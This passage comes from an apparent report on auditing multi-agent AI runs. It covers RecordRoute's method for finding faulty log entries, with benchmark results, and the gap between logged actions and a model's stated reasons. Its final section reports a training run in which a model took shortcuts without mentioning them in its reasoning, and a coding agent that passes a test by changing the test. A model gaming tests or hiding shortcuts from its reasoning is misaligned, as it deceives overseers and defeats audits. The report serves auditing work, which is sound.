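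LangGraph allows more changes during a run than Graph Harness does, including routes that a model chooses. The paper describes LangGraph as the better tool for exploratory tasks, whose structure emerges during the work. Graph Harness is intended for tasks whose dependencies are known in advance.

Graph Harness is a design with no working system or experimental results. The paper proposes a seven-group experiment to measure the effect of each feature separately. Until someone runs it, only the paper's argument supports the claim that fixed plan versions make audits easier. The record would also need to include each step's inputs, as PROV-AGENT's does, to show what the step actually received.

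### RecordRoute: finding the faulty entry by its wording

Once an auditor has a record of a failed run, software can suggest where to look first. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that identifies the responsible agent, the step and the type of error. The method learns from labelled failures which words and word fragments tend to distinguish the faulty entry from the others in the same run, and it uses no task graph.

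RecordRoute converts each entry $i$ into a list of numbers $\phi_i$ that describes its wording, and multiplies these by learned weights $w$ to get a score:

$$\rho_i = w^\top \phi_i.$$

During training, it compares the faulty entry with each other entry and adjusts the weights so that the faulty one scores higher. On a new run, it selects the entry with the highest score. A second classifier then identifies the type of error from the task, the selected entry and details such as that entry's position, without using the other entries.

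Duan and colleagues tested it on Who&When Pro, whose errors are injected, and on two sets of natural failures, TraceElephant and CatchBench. CatchBench reuses 126 failures from Who&When. The table gives step-level accuracy in percent. The Who&When Pro figures are averages over agent frameworks.

| Method | Who&When Pro | TraceElephant | CatchBench | CatchBench, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first step | 34.8 | 5.5 | 15.9 | 51.6 |
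| GRADE's execution features | 46.0 | 8.7 | 21.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, without training on failures | 62.3 | 23.9 | 18.3 | 53.2 |
| ASCon | 77.1 | 18.8 | 34.9 | 72.5 |
| RecordRoute | 88.5 | 27.1 | 37.5 | 77.8 |

RecordRoute scored highest on all three, but it scored much lower on natural failures than on injected ones. On TraceElephant, it found only about seven more of the 218 faulty steps than Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model not trained on these failures.

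Another test suggests that the high score on Who&When Pro doesn't depend much on what the entries mean. Duan and colleagues masked content words and numbers, leaving punctuation, word lengths and common function words. Across all runs, accuracy fell only from 90.9% to 86.8%. The method may have learned the format of a faulty entry or a side effect of injecting the error. Xu and Gao raised the same concern about models trained on this benchmark.

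The learned patterns also carry over poorly to some new pipelines. When Duan and colleagues left each agent framework out of training in turn, RecordRoute found the right step in 49.0% of all runs, slightly below the 49.4% from always choosing the last step. When each framework counted equally, RecordRoute did better, with 55.0% against 29.1% for the last-step rule. An auditor of an unfamiliar pipeline can't know in advance which result is more representative.

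Zhao's tool *auditable* scored 15.9% on CatchBench, the same as always choosing the first step. Without recorded dependencies, it had to treat every step as dependent on all earlier steps, so it always ranked the first step highest.

RecordRoute was more convincing at identifying the type of error. With its choice of agent and step held fixed, it got the agent, step and error type all right in 77.5% of Who&When Pro runs when it read only the selected entry, compared with 69.3% when it read the whole trace. Claude Sonnet 5.5, given the same agent and step on 128 of the runs, also did better with only the selected entry, getting all three right in 41.4% of them, compared with 32.8% with the whole trace.

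An auditor could use RecordRoute to decide which entries to read first, but not to check whether the record is complete. It always selects one of the entries it receives, so if the faulty step is missing, it will wrongly identify another step as faulty.

### Logged actions and a model's reasons

Even a complete, unaltered record can contain a false explanation. When the surrounding software logs that an agent opened a file or sent a message, the entry doesn't depend on the agent's account. But the model itself fills in any field for the agent's reason in a task graph node, and that reason may be untrue or leave out what mattered.

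*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who looked for shortcuts only in the written reasoning would have missed a larger share of them after the penalty than before.

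Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The percentages come from one training run and may not apply to other models, but the run shows that training can make a model's reasoning less informative without improving its behaviour. A more detailed graph can't correct this if its extra fields contain the same incomplete reasoning.

Recorded actions provide a partial check on an agent's stated reasoning. If a coding agent passes a test by changing the test instead of fixing the program, its reasoning may not mention the change, but a log of file edits will show it if the log includes their contents. The auditor still has to compare the edit with the task to recognise the shortcut. The developers whom Yan and colleagues interviewed preferred recorded actions to agents' summaries for much the same reason. An observed file access is also better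 evidence of a dependency edge than a model's statement that it used the file.

Some of the reasons an agent gives are harder to check than others. Suppose the search agent in the Lisbon run writes that it chose four sights because they met all the traveller's limits. Its recorded input doesn't contain the six-hour limit, so the auditor can tell that the agent had no basis for that claim. If it writes instead that it chose the sights because they were close together, the auditor might be able to confirm the distances from the record, but not that they were the reason for the choice. To test that, the auditor could change the distances in the input, run the step many times, and see whether the choice changes. This requires access to the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time of the audit.
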